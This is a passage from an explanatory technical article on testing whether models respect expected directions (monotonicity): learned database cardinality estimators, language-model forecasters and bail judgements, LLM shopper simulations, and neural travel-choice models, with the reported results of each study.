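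Besides proving that at least one of the two estimates is wrong, a violation sets a minimum for the error. Database researchers measure accuracy by the Q-error, the factor by which an estimate misses the true count in either direction, so a perfect estimate has a Q-error of 1. Suppose that the narrower query's estimate is *k* times the broader one's. Then

$$\frac{\hat C(n)}{C(n)} \times \frac{C(b)}{\hat C(b)} = k \times \frac{C(b)}{C(n)} \ge k .$$

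The first factor is how much too high the narrower query's estimate is, and the second is how much too low the broader query's estimate is. Their product is at least *k*, so at least one of the two estimates has a Q-error of $\sqrt{k}$ or more.

The analyst still has to construct the narrower query correctly, because tightening a condition inside a negation makes the query broader. For example, at least as many customers have never placed an order above £200 as have never placed one above £100. The data must also stay the same between the two queries.

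### Why learned estimators break the rule

Many databases estimate row counts from histograms, which divide a column's values into ranges and record how many rows fall in each. Widening a query adds more of these counts to the total, so the estimate cannot fall. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Theory of Generalization in Selectivity Learning*, contrast this with models that learn to convert the description of a query directly into a row count. Such a model can have negative weights, and nothing in its design prevents a wider query from getting a lower estimate. In one of their examples, an estimator assigns −0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 of the table to three data points. The shares add up to 1, but a query for the last two points gets an estimate of 1.1, more than the whole table. If an estimator's values for the parts of a query always add up to its value for the whole, a wider query can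 get a lower estimate only when the estimator has assigned a negative number of rows to the part the narrower query left out.

Researchers turned to learned estimators because they can be much more accurate than traditional ones. In *Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2020) compared five learned methods with nine traditional ones on four datasets. The best learned method beat the traditional methods on nearly every measure, and its largest error was up to 14 times smaller than that of the best traditional method. But when the team narrowed one condition from the range 320–800 to 340–740, the estimate from LW-XGB, a model built from decision trees, rose by 60.8% while the true count fell. By the inequality above, at least one of the two estimates was off by a factor of 1.27 or more.

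They then proposed five rules that any estimator should obey, and checked the five learned ones against them.

| Rule | Requirement | Estimators that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A stricter condition does not raise the estimate | Naru, MSCN, LW-XGB, LW-NN |
| Consistency | If a range is split, the estimates for the parts add up to the estimate for the whole | Naru, MSCN, LW-XGB, LW-NN |
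| Stability | The same query always gets the same estimate | Naru |
| Fidelity-A | A query that covers every possible value returns the whole table | MSCN, LW-XGB, LW-NN |
| Fidelity-B | An impossible condition, such as "at least 100 and at most 10", returns nothing | MSCN, LW-XGB, LW-NN |

MSCN, LW-XGB and LW-NN convert queries directly into counts. Naru learns how the data are distributed, but estimates the counts for range queries by random sampling. When Wang and colleagues ran the same query through Naru 2,000 times, the estimates ranged from 0 to 5,992, against a true count of 1,036. They attribute Naru's violations of monotonicity to this randomness. The fifth estimator, DeepDB, combines histograms using only addition and multiplication, and it satisfied every rule.

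### The MonoM study

Using a database of films, *MonoM* (Yi, Feng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often MSCN, a neural network, violates monotonicity, and tried to train it to do so less often. The original queries were of little use for this because they differed in several conditions at once or had ranges that only partly overlapped. The researchers therefore wrote a program that generates pairs of queries that differ in only one range, with one query's range inside the other's. In their example, both queries join the same three tables and ask for films made after 1880, but one asks for films made before 1968 and the other for films made before 1967.

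The program produced 81,555 queries, which formed 90,028 comparable pairs, for evaluating the models. During training, the penalty was computed from a smaller set of 5,000 queries and 5,000 pairs.

A pair scores 1 if the broader query's estimate is at least as high as the narrower one's, and 0 otherwise. The MonoM score is the average over all pairs, so it equals one minus the violation rate of a weak test with zero tolerance. The paper's formal definition instead gives a point when the narrower query has the higher estimate. This must be a slip, since the rest of the paper treats a high score as good.

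MSCN normally learns by minimising its average Q-error on the training queries. Yi and colleagues added a penalty for pairs in the wrong order:

$$R = \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Bigl[S\bigl(D(w(b_i), w(n_i))\bigr) - S\bigl(D(\hat C(b_i), \hat C(n_i))\bigr)\Bigr]^2, \qquad S(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-cx}} .$$

Here $b_i$ and $n_i$ are the broader and narrower queries in pair *i*, *m* is the number of pairs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *w* gives the width of a query's range. Comparing widths is enough to tell which query is broader, so the penalty needs no true row counts. *D* measures the difference between two values, either by subtraction or as a proportion of the larger value. *S* turns a positive difference into a number near 1 and a negative one into a number near 0, more sharply when *c* is large. Each pair therefore adds almost 1 to the sum if it is in the wrong order and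 almost nothing otherwise.

| Penalty strength λ | MonoM score | Violation rate | Median Q-error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | .904 | 9.6% | 5.105 |
| 0.1 | .921 | 7.9% | 4.467 |
| 1 | .924 | 7.6% | 5.232 |
| 10 | .9236 | 7.6% | 5.130 |

Without a penalty, MSCN put about 8,640 of the 90,028 pairs in the wrong order. The weakest penalty reduced that number by 1,530, or about 18%. A penalty a hundred times stronger reduced it only slightly more. Yi and colleagues also compared the two versions of *D* at the weakest strength. Plain subtraction gave a best score of .924 and a best median Q-error of 3.910, compared with .921 and 4.157 for the proportional version. The best score and the best Q-error may come from different values of *c*.

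Yi and colleagues suggest that a very strong penalty harms accuracy during training and so prevents the model from learning the order. The shape of the penalty may be another reason. In some runs *c* was 10,000, which means that, with the proportional version of *D*, a pair whose estimates are in the wrong order by more than about 0.2% adds practically 1 to the sum. Narrowing the gap a little barely changes this. Training makes small adjustments that reduce the total, so the penalty gives almost no guidance on how to correct the larger violations.

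The effect on accuracy was mixed. With the weakest penalty, the median Q-error fell by 12.5%, which Yi and colleagues attribute to less overfitting, but the range covering the middle half of the Q-errors got slightly worse at both ends, moving from 2.0–14.0 to 2.2–15.1. With the two stronger penalties, the median rose by about 2.5% and 0.5% (misprinted in the paper as 0.0242% and 0.005%). Yi and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and they selected the penalised models by their scores on the same pairs they report, so small differences between rows of the table mean little. The results show that a penalty of this kind can reduce violations without much loss of accuracy, but most violations remain.

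### Guaranteeing the order by design

Another approach is to build a model that cannot violate the rule. *Consistent and Flexible Selectivity Estimation for High-Dimensional Data* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) does this for queries that count the items, such as images, within a given distance of an example. Increasing the distance can never reduce the count. The paper's network, SelNet, predicts a non-negative number of added items for each increase in distance, then sums these numbers. *Monotonic Cardinality Estimation of Similarity Selection* (2020) had used a similar idea.

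On six datasets, SelNet's mean squared error was two to five times lower than the next best model's. A model can therefore guarantee monotonicity and still be accurate, but the guarantee alone does not make it accurate, since another monotone design in the same comparison did worse than several models with no guarantee.

The unconstrained models put between 5% and 22% of pairs in the wrong order, across all 4,950 pairs of 100 distances per query. These rates are not comparable with MSCN's 9.6%, which comes from a different task and way of generating pairs. The guarantee covers only the distance, but an estimator for ordinary queries would need a guarantee for every condition a user might tighten.

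### Accurate estimates in the wrong order

Suppose that a broad query returns 1,000 rows and a slightly narrower one returns 990. The table shows two estimators.

| | Broad query (1,000 rows) | Narrow query (990 rows) | Larger Q-error | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator A | 950 | 1,010 | 1.05 | Wrong |
| Estimator B | 10,000 | 9,900 | 10 | Right |

Estimator A violates the rule, although its estimates are only 5% too low on the first query and 2% too high on the second, and few databases are this accurate. Estimator B passes, although both its estimates are ten times too high. We also cannot tell from the violation which of A's estimates is worse. Lowering the estimate for the second, narrower query to 950 would satisfy the rule but double that estimate's error. Replacing both estimates with their average, 980, would also satisfy the rule and would bring both closer to the truth.

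Estimator A fails because the true counts differ by only 1%, less than its errors. Suppose its errors are typically about 5% and independent from one query to the next. If narrowing the query removes 1% of the rows, the estimates will be in the wrong order about 44% of the time. This falls to about 7% if narrowing removes a tenth of the rows, and to practically zero if it removes half. The same model will therefore have a higher violation rate on a test set full of closely spaced pairs, such as film queries that differ by one year, than on one with widely spaced pairs.

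Errors on similar queries are far from independent. If errors with a median Q-error of 5.1 were independent and centred on the truth, about 40% of pairs would be in the wrong order, even if every narrower query returned half as many rows. MSCN's violation rate was 9.6%, so it must make much the same error on both queries in most pairs, which preserves their order. A model can therefore have a low violation rate even when its estimates are very inaccurate.

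### What a violation costs

A reversed pair affects the running time only if it changes the plan. Suppose a database uses one method for results below 1,000 rows and another for larger ones. Estimator A would make it use the small-result method for the broad query and the large-result method for the narrow one. If the threshold is in the right place, however, the two methods take about equally long near 1,000 rows, so the mistake adds little running time. Larger errors are more dangerous. Stoian, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *How Out-of-Bounds Are Your Cardinality Estimates?*, explain that a severe underestimate can make a database choose a plan that suits only small results, or run out of memory.

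The clearest evidence of practical harm comes from conventional databases. In *CERT*, Ba and Rigger (2023) turned the rule into a metamorphic test with 12 ways of making a query more restrictive. The test reads the estimates without executing the queries. It found violations in 0.28% of queries on MySQL, 0.27% on TiDB and 0.05% on CockroachDB. They reported 13 distinct problems, of which developers fixed two and confirmed another nine.

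In one of these, a double-counting error in the code led CockroachDB to estimate 20 rows for a query and 60 for a more restrictive version. After the developers corrected the error, the first estimate rose to 60, and a test query that also joined a third table ran 20% faster because the database joined the tables in a better order. The other fix, which also corrected an inaccurate estimate exposed by a violation, made a test query 17% faster.

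Even here, developers do not treat every violation as a fault. Databases sometimes execute two similar queries in different ways and calculate their estimates by different rules of thumb. In one example, the estimates were 2 rows for the broader query and 3 for the narrower. At least one estimate had to be wrong, but the developers considered the two numbers incomparable, and Ba and Rigger excluded such pairs from their test. They also doubt that the method would lead to many repairs in learned estimators. Unlike a faulty formula, a trained network has no single line of code that a programmer could correct to fix a reversal.

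Wang and colleagues note that users expect a query to run faster when they add a condition, and may be confused when it does not. When a learned model gives a bad estimate, developers can't easily tell whether it is an ordinary error or a bug. Leis and colleagues list unpredictability among the drawbacks of learned estimators, which industry had not widely adopted by 2025.

Stoian and colleagues use a different logical check that identifies which estimate is wrong. Suppose that three keys occur once, once and twice in one table, and once, twice and three times in another, but the database has not recorded which frequency belongs to which key. Joining the tables matches every row in one with every row in the other that has the same key. The result must have at least 1×3 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 7 rows and at most 1×1 + 1×2 + 2×3 = 9. Any estimate outside this range must be wrong, with no need to compare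 it with a second query, and its error is at least its distance from the range. On one benchmark, moving such estimates to the nearest limit reduced the median Q-error of Microsoft's Fabric data warehouse from 16.8 to 8.8.

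## Language models that forecast events and judge bail

Violations of an expected direction are harder to interpret on text than on database queries, even when the direction follows from logic. A program can tighten one condition of a query and leave the rest unchanged, but changing one detail in a tweet, a question about the future or a description of a defendant requires editing the words, which may change more than the analyst intended. A language model may also give different answers to the same text.

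### Adding an insult to a complaint

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models. One of its three types of test is the "directional expectation test", a metamorphic test for text. In one example, the program adds a negative sentence such as "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline, then runs a sentiment classifier, which scores how positive a text is, on both versions. The classifier fails if the second score is more positive by over 0.1. In another test, the program adds praise, and the classifier fails if the score falls by over 0.1.

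The team tested three commercial services and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained on film reviews.

| Classifier | Score rises after an insult | Score falls after praise |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.8% | 12.6% |
| Google | 34.6% | 12.4% |
| Amazon | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| BERT | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa | 13.2% | 10.2% |

Of the two research models, RoBERTa was more accurate than BERT on film reviews (94.8% against 92.7%) but failed both tests far more often. The Microsoft team found previously unknown bugs in a five-hour session with CheckList, even though its service had already been tested and repaired many times.

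These are weak tests, so a classifier that ignored the added sentence would pass. A strict test would be unreasonable, because a score that is already the lowest possible cannot fall. The tolerance is also generous, since a classifier whose score rose by 0.09 after every insult would never fail. The expectation about praise is less reliable than the one about insults. "You are brilliant" at the end of a complaint about a cancelled flight is probably sarcasm, so a classifier may be right to lower its score.

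### Forecasts that cannot go backwards

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave a general rule for tasks where nobody can yet check the answers. Suppose that whenever two or more inputs satisfy a relation *R*, the true answers must satisfy a relation *S*. A model *f* is consistent if its own answers always do so too. For two inputs *a* and *b*, this means that

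$$R(a, b) \implies S\bigl(f(a), f(b)\bigr).$$

For example, a team must get through the group stage to win the football World Cup, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the model gives 40% for the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but this rule isn't enough to tell which.

To test forecasts over time, Fluri and colleagues wrote 50 questions about quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record or the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest. They asked each question for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040.

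The expected direction follows from logic, because runners can equal or beat a standing record but cannot make it slower (though officials can annul it). If the record time falls or stays the same in every possible future, so must its average and its median. A forecaster whose average or median estimate for 2032 is slower than the one for 2028 has therefore made inconsistent forecasts. Showing only that one of the five forecasts is wrong would mean little, because numerical forecasts are rarely exactly right.

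The violation score uses Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which measures how well the order of the forecasts matches the order of the years. When all five forecasts differ, the score is

$$\frac{1-\rho}{2} = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{5} d_i^2 ,$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places between a forecast's actual rank and its correct one. The table shows some scores for a quantity that should rise, with 1 for the smallest forecast and 5 for the largest.

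| Order of the forecasts from 2025 to 2040 | Score |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 | 0.05 |
| 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 | 0.20 |
| 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.50 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.00 |

Fluri and colleagues call a violation "strong" if it scores above 0.2, so swapping two neighbouring years does not count as strong. The score also penalises ties, so a sequence that stays flat for four dates and then rises scores 0.15, although it never reverses. The average score therefore mixes flat responses with real violations, but the count of strong violations does not. Like a violation rate, neither measures the size of a reversal.

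The researchers asked the model each question several times and took the median answer, using three queries at temperature 0 and six at temperature 0.5. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

| Model | Temperature | Strong violations | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0 | 42% | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.5 | 26% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 16% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | 12% | 0.11 |

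Of the 120 possible orders of five different forecasts, 99 score above 0.2, so a random order would produce a strong violation 82.5% of the time. Both models produced strong violations much less often than that, and GPT-4 did so less often than GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4's rates at the two temperatures differ by only two questions out of 50, which is too few to show an effect of temperature.

### Crimes that help a defendant

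The same researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether courts should release defendants on bail. For each of 1,560 people from the COMPAS data, they wrote ten altered versions of the person's record, five more serious and five less serious. Each version changed one or two of four entries: the current charge and the numbers of prior crimes, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanours. Age and sex stayed the same. The model could answer yes, no or undecided. A violation occurred if, for example, it answered "no" for the original record but "yes" or "undecided" for a more serious one.

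| Temperature | People with a violation | Yes became no for a better record | No became yes for a worse record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 (5.0%) | 7 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 21 (1.35%) | 1 | 1 |

Most of the violations involved an undecided answer. The violation rate is per person, and each person had ten chances to produce a violation. If each of the 78 people had only one violation, the rate per comparison at temperature 0 would be 0.5%. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the rate is low because only a few entries describe each defendant, which makes it easy for a model to apply a simple rule.

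The expectation here is about how courts ought to treat people, and it does not follow from logic or from any fact about crime. A violation therefore shows that the model would treat somebody unfairly, but not that either answer is factually wrong. A model could pass the test by refusing bail to everyone.

Fluri and colleagues chose this expectation because it would be unfair to release a defendant on account of an additional crime, even if that crime were associated with a lower risk of reoffending. Earlier researchers, including Christakis and colleagues in the COMPAS test described above, had expected the predicted risk of reoffending to rise with the number of crimes. But past some point, an additional crime might be associated with a lower risk, for reasons nobody has thought of. Fluri and colleagues found similar inconsistencies when they asked about reoffending instead, but those are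 weaker evidence against the model.

### When one event implies another

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to ten rules of probability in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. The directional one is the implication check. If event *P* implies event *Q*, *P* cannot be more probable than *Q*. For example, a team cannot be more likely to win the World Cup than to survive the group stage.

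They measure a violation by how much money a trader could make from it. Imagine that the model's probabilities are prices in a betting market, where a trader who moves the price of an event from *p* to *r* gains ln(*r*/*p*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)) if it does not. Suppose the model gives *p* for *P* and a lower probability *q* for *Q*. The trader can move both prices to a value in between and profit whatever happens. Choosing that value to make the smallest possible profit as large as it can be gives a guaranteed profit of

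$$V = -2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{pq} + \sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}\right).$$

A pair fails if *V* is at least 0.01, which allows small differences. Probabilities of 60% for *P* and 50% for *Q* just fail, with *V* = 0.0102, while 52% and 48% pass. The tolerance is tighter near zero, where 5% and 1% fail with *V* = 0.016, although they are also four percentage points apart. This is sensible, because the difference between 1% and 5% matters more to a bettor than the difference between 48% and 52%.

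OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, failed the implication check on 27% of pairs built from prediction-market questions and 18% of pairs built from news articles. It did much worse on negation, which requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%, failing on 58% and 52% of pairs, respectively. This may be partly because the implication check leaves more room for error. When *P* is much less likely than *Q*, both forecasts can be somewhat wrong and still be in the right order, but almost any error in forecasting an event or its opposite makes the sum differ from 100%.

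Paleka and colleagues found that, among the models they tested, forecasters with smaller implication violations tended to be more accurate. The correlation was moderate on market questions (0.51) and weak on news questions (0.21). Results on a check of conditional probabilities correlated much more strongly with accuracy (0.92 and 0.71, respectively). A forecaster can pass the implication check without skill by answering 50% to every question.

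### How newer models do

The violations have become smaller but still occur. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, with access to web search. For each of 1,587 forecasting questions, they used another language model to write a series of related events, each of which implied the next. GPT-5.1 then estimated the probability of each event separately. Its estimates should never have fallen from one event to the next, but they fell by an average of 1.9 percentage points per step, counting steps without a fall as zero. That average could come from many small falls or a few large ones.

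*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports better results from a similar check on live forecasting questions. It tested chains of outcomes in which each implies the next, and most of the models did very well. One likely reason is that the outcomes in a chain all belong to a single event, so a model sees them side by side and can put them in order. GPT-5.1 could not do this because it received one question at a time. If so, its difficulty was less in understanding that one event implies another than in giving consistent answers to questions asked separately.

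*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) applied two checks to five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3. The first tested the conjunction rule, which says that two things together cannot be more probable than one of them alone. The models broke it on 0–10% of items. The second presented evidence in four steps of increasing strength, which should move the probability steadily in one direction. The models did much worse on this check, with reversal rates of 27–47%. For the three models tested in ten languages, the rates were similar in every language.

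Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant corrects one-step errors more readily than errors across a sequence. Some of the gap may arise because four steps of evidence offer three chances to fail, if a single reversal fails the whole sequence. The tests also rest on different grounds, since the conjunction rule follows from logic, while ranking evidence by strength takes judgement.

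Models from late 2025 and early 2026 still show the old failures, most clearly when they answer related questions separately or weigh several pieces of evidence. There is no comparable new count for bail decisions, and the GPT-3.5-turbo figures are weak evidence of what a current model would do.

Correcting the order of two forecasts is easy, but doing so without making an accurate forecast worse is harder. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that assigns a 40% chance to a candidate winning by at least 1% of the vote, and a 50% chance to the same candidate winning by at least 5%. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the repair makes it worse. Even then, the sum of the squared errors falls from 0.04 to 0.025, because the second forecast improves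 by more than the first worsens.

The table compares four ways of reducing the violations. Accuracy is measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a negative change is an improvement.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in size of ordering violations |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to reconcile related forecasts | −9.3% | −82.5% |
| Ensemble of ten runs per question | −6.6% | −53.5% |
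| Moving forecasts to the nearest consistent values | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |

The trained model takes the forecaster's written reasoning as input, along with its probabilities. Without the reasoning, its improvement in accuracy shrinks from 9.3% to 2.7%. The reasoning helps because it contains evidence about which of two conflicting forecasts to trust, which can't be determined from the violation alone.

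### Random reversals and stable ones

If a model's answers vary from one query to the next, a reversal may be due to chance. The noise formula given earlier shows how often this happens. An analyst can test whether a reversal is stable by querying the model many times with each version of the text and comparing the average answers.

Suppose a model grants bail in 8 of 20 queries on a defendant's original record and in 12 of 20 on a worse one. The difference is 20 percentage points, but its standard error is about 15 points, so it could easily be chance. If the same proportions appear in 200 queries of each version, the standard error falls to about 5 points and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The analyst should leave the first queries out of this calculation because they are why this case was suspected, and among 1,560 people some will show a reversal by luck.

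The ten-run ensemble in the table provides a rough test of whether GPT-5.1's average forecasts are in the right order. Averaging ten runs divides the spread of independent noise by √10. If the noise is normally distributed and the average forecasts are all in the right order, the reversals should shrink by at least 1 − 1/√10, or 68%. They shrank by only 53%, which suggests that some of the average forecasts are in the wrong order, although occasional large errors could also explain the shortfall.

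Repeating a question word for word does not remove the effect of its wording, however. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo the same question four times and found that the probabilities differed by more than 0.2 for about 6% of questions. When they used four different wordings with the same meaning, the share was about 31%. A reversal that persists across a hundred identical queries may therefore come from the phrasing rather than from the fact the analyst altered. Testing each version in several wordings would help separate the two. Fluri and colleagues repeated identical questions as a control only for the paraphrase test, so the control does not show how many of their time-series violations were random. For a sample of those violations, they plotted six GPT-4 answers per year, and in at least one case no steadily rising or falling line would fit through the spread of answers.

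A random reversal can still matter, because a court that consulted the model once would act on a single sampled answer, and consistency on average would not help the defendant. Fluri and colleagues argue that a model that often contradicts itself through randomness alone should not be trusted with high-stakes decisions either.

### What a price implies about the shop

A reversal that is stable across repetitions and wordings may still not be a response to the changed fact alone. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, point out that a prompt leaves most of the situation unstated, and that changing one fact can change what the model infers about the rest. The analyst cannot hold these unstated details fixed as they could the other columns in a table of inputs.

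The researchers tested this with 40 grocery products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price. For each product and price, they asked GPT-4o-mini 50 times whether it would buy the product as a customer. They also surveyed 1,000 people, using randomly drawn prices, and kept 991 of them. The people bought less as the price rose, but the model's purchases first rose and then fell, even when the researchers left out the price of zero.

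To see what else changed with the stated price, the researchers asked the model to fill in blanks about the same situation. As the stated price rose, so did the model's answers for the price the customer had paid last time, the price of a competing product and the number of days before the product expired. Such links are realistic, since high prices often go with expensive shops and fresher goods, but they mean that the simulated customer at the higher price is also shopping under different conditions.

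In the notation of causal inference, the researchers wanted *P*(buy | do(price)), the probability of a purchase when somebody sets the price. A model could equally read the prompt as a request for *P*(buy | price), the probability among customers who happen to meet that price. These probabilities differ, so one answer can't be correct for both, however capable the model is. The railway example had the same problem because its expensive trains were also fast, but here the confounding variable is missing from the input.

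Stating the missing facts helped only partly. Adding demographic details improved the curve but did not correct it. When the researchers also stated a competitor's price for Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought if Coca-Cola cost no more than the competitor and refused otherwise. Real demand does not drop so abruptly, and mentioning the competitor had given it too much weight. In a further test with up to 30 personal characteristics, the first additions reduced the error and later ones increased it.

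Gui and Toubia recommend "unblinding", which means telling the model about the experiment. In their revised prompt, they tell it that the price is random, what its range is and that the customer does not know this. The revised prompt reduced the error in predicted purchase probabilities for every model they tried, by 1% to over 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error fell from 53 to 40 percentage points. Training the model on the survey data and unblinding it reduced the error to 11 points on products outside the training data. The revised prompt also changes the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behavior, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of explaining the experiment.

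In a later study, *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) kept the original prompt and added an introduction describing the experiment. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. None of the five reproduced the human pattern with the original prompt alone, so stronger reasoning was not enough to solve the problem. All five reproduced it once the introduction was added. In its written reasoning, GPT-4o had treated a price of zero as a probable mistake and declined to buy, which suggests a more specific cause. With the introduction, it treated the product as free. The zero price cannot be the whole explanation, because Gui and Toubia found the upside-down U without it.

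Unblinding the model also changes what a sign check measures. Researchers usually keep human participants blind to a study's purpose so that they do not adjust their behaviour to what the researchers seem to want. A model told that the price is under study may reproduce the textbook law of demand, and a downward-sloping curve would then be weak evidence of how it responds to prices in ordinary use. An analyst who wants to know how a deployed shopping assistant behaves should test it with the prompts it will receive in use, and describe any reversal of the expected sign as a response to the whole prompt.

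The strength of the objection depends on the reason for expecting a given relationship. It does not excuse contradictory nested forecasts, because both questions concern the same future. Whatever a model assumes about Argentina, the team cannot win the World Cup without getting through the group stage. The objection applies in part to the bail test. An extra conviction might lead a model to assume that the defendant has been on bail before and returned to court. Releasing the defendant for that reason would still reward the additional crime, so the fairness rule still applies, but predicting a lower risk of reoffending for the same reason might be correct. The objection is strongest against tests that add evidence step by step. A fourth piece of good news about a start-up may make a reader suspect that its founder wrote the description, and the reader could then reasonably lower their estimate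 of its chances.

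## Neural networks that predict travel choices

Models of travel choice usually take a table of numbers instead of a written prompt, so an analyst can raise the cost of driving and leave every other entry unchanged. Analysts already know that people should choose a way of travelling less often when it costs more. For decades, planners could check that the standard model followed this pattern by reading a single number in it. Neural networks often fit travel surveys better, but they have no single number that planners can check in this way.

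### One coefficient for everyone

The standard model is the multinomial logit. It gives each option *i*, such as driving or taking the train, a score called its utility, and converts the utilities into probabilities:

$$V_i = \alpha_i + \beta_t t_i + \beta_c c_i, \qquad P_i = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}} .$$

Here $t_i$ and $c_i$ are the option's travel time and cost, and $\alpha_i$ is its general appeal, which may depend on the traveller's age or income. In the theory behind the formula, which Salvadé and Hillel (2026) set out in *A unified interpretable choice modelling framework with non-linear utility functions*, each person picks the option with the highest utility, part of which the analyst cannot observe. The logit formula follows from a particular assumption about how the unobserved part varies. Training selects the coefficients that make the recorded choices most probable.

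When the cost of option *i* rises, its probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial P_i}{\partial c_i} = \beta_c\, P_i\,(1 - P_i).$$

Both $P_i$ and $1 - P_i$ are positive, so the slope has the same sign as $\beta_c$ for every traveller, though its size varies with $P_i$. If $\beta_c$ is −0.2 per pound, a one-pound rise in cost makes a traveller with a 50% chance of driving about 5 percentage points less likely to drive, and one with a 90% chance about 2 points less likely.

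However, nothing in the formula makes $\beta_c$ negative. Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep neural networks for choice analysis*, point out that an analyst can easily spot a positive cost coefficient and will then change the model or look for a fault in the data. Muñoz, Hess and colleagues (2026), in *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights*, list signs and behavioural plausibility among the things choice modellers consider alongside fit. Logit models therefore show the expected direction partly because analysts discard the ones that do not.

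A negative coefficient also does not prove that the model can predict a policy's effect. The coefficients describe associations in the data, as Yun, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling*. If a planner simulates higher incomes while holding car ownership fixed, the forecast leaves out the cars that richer people would buy.

### Why a network has no such coefficient

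A neural network computes the utilities in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. Feng and colleagues used a network with four hidden layers of 100 units each, with 30,000 weights between those layers alone. It converted its utilities into probabilities with the logit formula, so without the hidden layers it would have been a logit model.

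In such a network, the cost of driving can affect the utility of every option, and the slope becomes

$$\frac{\partial P_i}{\partial c_i} = P_i\left(\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial c_i} - \sum_j P_j \frac{\partial V_j}{\partial c_i}\right).$$

Each term depends on the traveller's other inputs and on the current cost, so the slope can be negative for one person and positive for another. An analyst therefore has to query the network for many travellers and costs. Checking only the utility of driving is not enough, because if a higher driving cost lowers that utility but lowers the utility of the train even more, the predicted probability of driving may rise.

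### The law of demand and its exceptions

The expectation comes from the law of demand, which states that people buy less of something as its price rises, if nothing else changes. Economists usually apply it to whole markets, and individuals do not always follow it. Some buyers take a high price as a sign of quality. In experiments on preference reversal, people choose one gamble over another but then put a higher price on the one they rejected. This undermines the assumption of stable preferences from which economists often derive individual demand, although it does not show that anyone's demand rises with price.

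The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that market demand would fall as prices rose even if individuals chose irrationally, because a higher price reduces what they can afford. But someone whose employer pays the fare may not respond to it at all. A model may therefore be right to predict that a few travellers' demand will stay flat or rise when the fare rises. That prediction is much harder to defend for most travellers or for the market as a whole.

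### Strong and weak regularity

Feng and colleagues proposed measuring how often a model follows the law of demand. For *N* travellers, their score is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left\{\frac{\Delta P_n}{\Delta c_n} < \varepsilon\right\},$$

where $\Delta P_n$ is the change in traveller *n*'s probability of choosing an option when its cost changes by a small amount $\Delta c_n$. The indicator **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. *Strong regularity* requires the probability to fall, so its threshold ε is zero in theory and a small negative number in practice. *Weak regularity* uses a small positive threshold, which also lets flat responses pass.

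The two scores together divide travellers into three groups. Strong regularity gives the share whose probability clearly falls, the difference between the scores gives the share with a flat response, and the rest respond in the wrong direction. The share responding in the wrong direction is the violation rate, calculated from one comparison per traveller with a tolerance on the slope. A single slope cannot distinguish a sign error from a regularity failure, because it does not show the rest of the traveller's curve.

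Even logit with a negative cost coefficient scored only 99.8% on strong regularity in Chicago and 99.3% in London, though it scored 100% on weak regularity in both. The factor $P_i(1-P_i)$ in its slope is 0.25 for a traveller with a 50% chance of driving but only 0.001 for one with a 99.9% chance. The second traveller's slope is still negative but 250 times smaller, so it may not fall below the negative threshold used for strong regularity.

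### Chicago and London

The Chicago data came from a 2018–2019 survey of 26,099 trips, and the London data came from a survey of 81,086 trips. Feng and colleagues merged walking and cycling into one option and kept driving and public transport as the other two. In the main experiment, they took 10,000 trips from each city, used 7,000 for training and 1,000 for tuning, and tested the models on the other 2,000. They trained each network ten times and averaged the results.

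The measure of fit was the log-likelihood, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to the options people chose. Values closer to zero are better. In Chicago, the plain network scored −1,351.9 and logit scored −1,426.3. These scores correspond to a typical (geometric mean) probability for the chosen option of 51% under the network and 49% under logit. But the network's strong regularity was only 88.8%, and its weak regularity was 92.2%, meaning that it predicted a response in the wrong direction for 7.8% of travellers.

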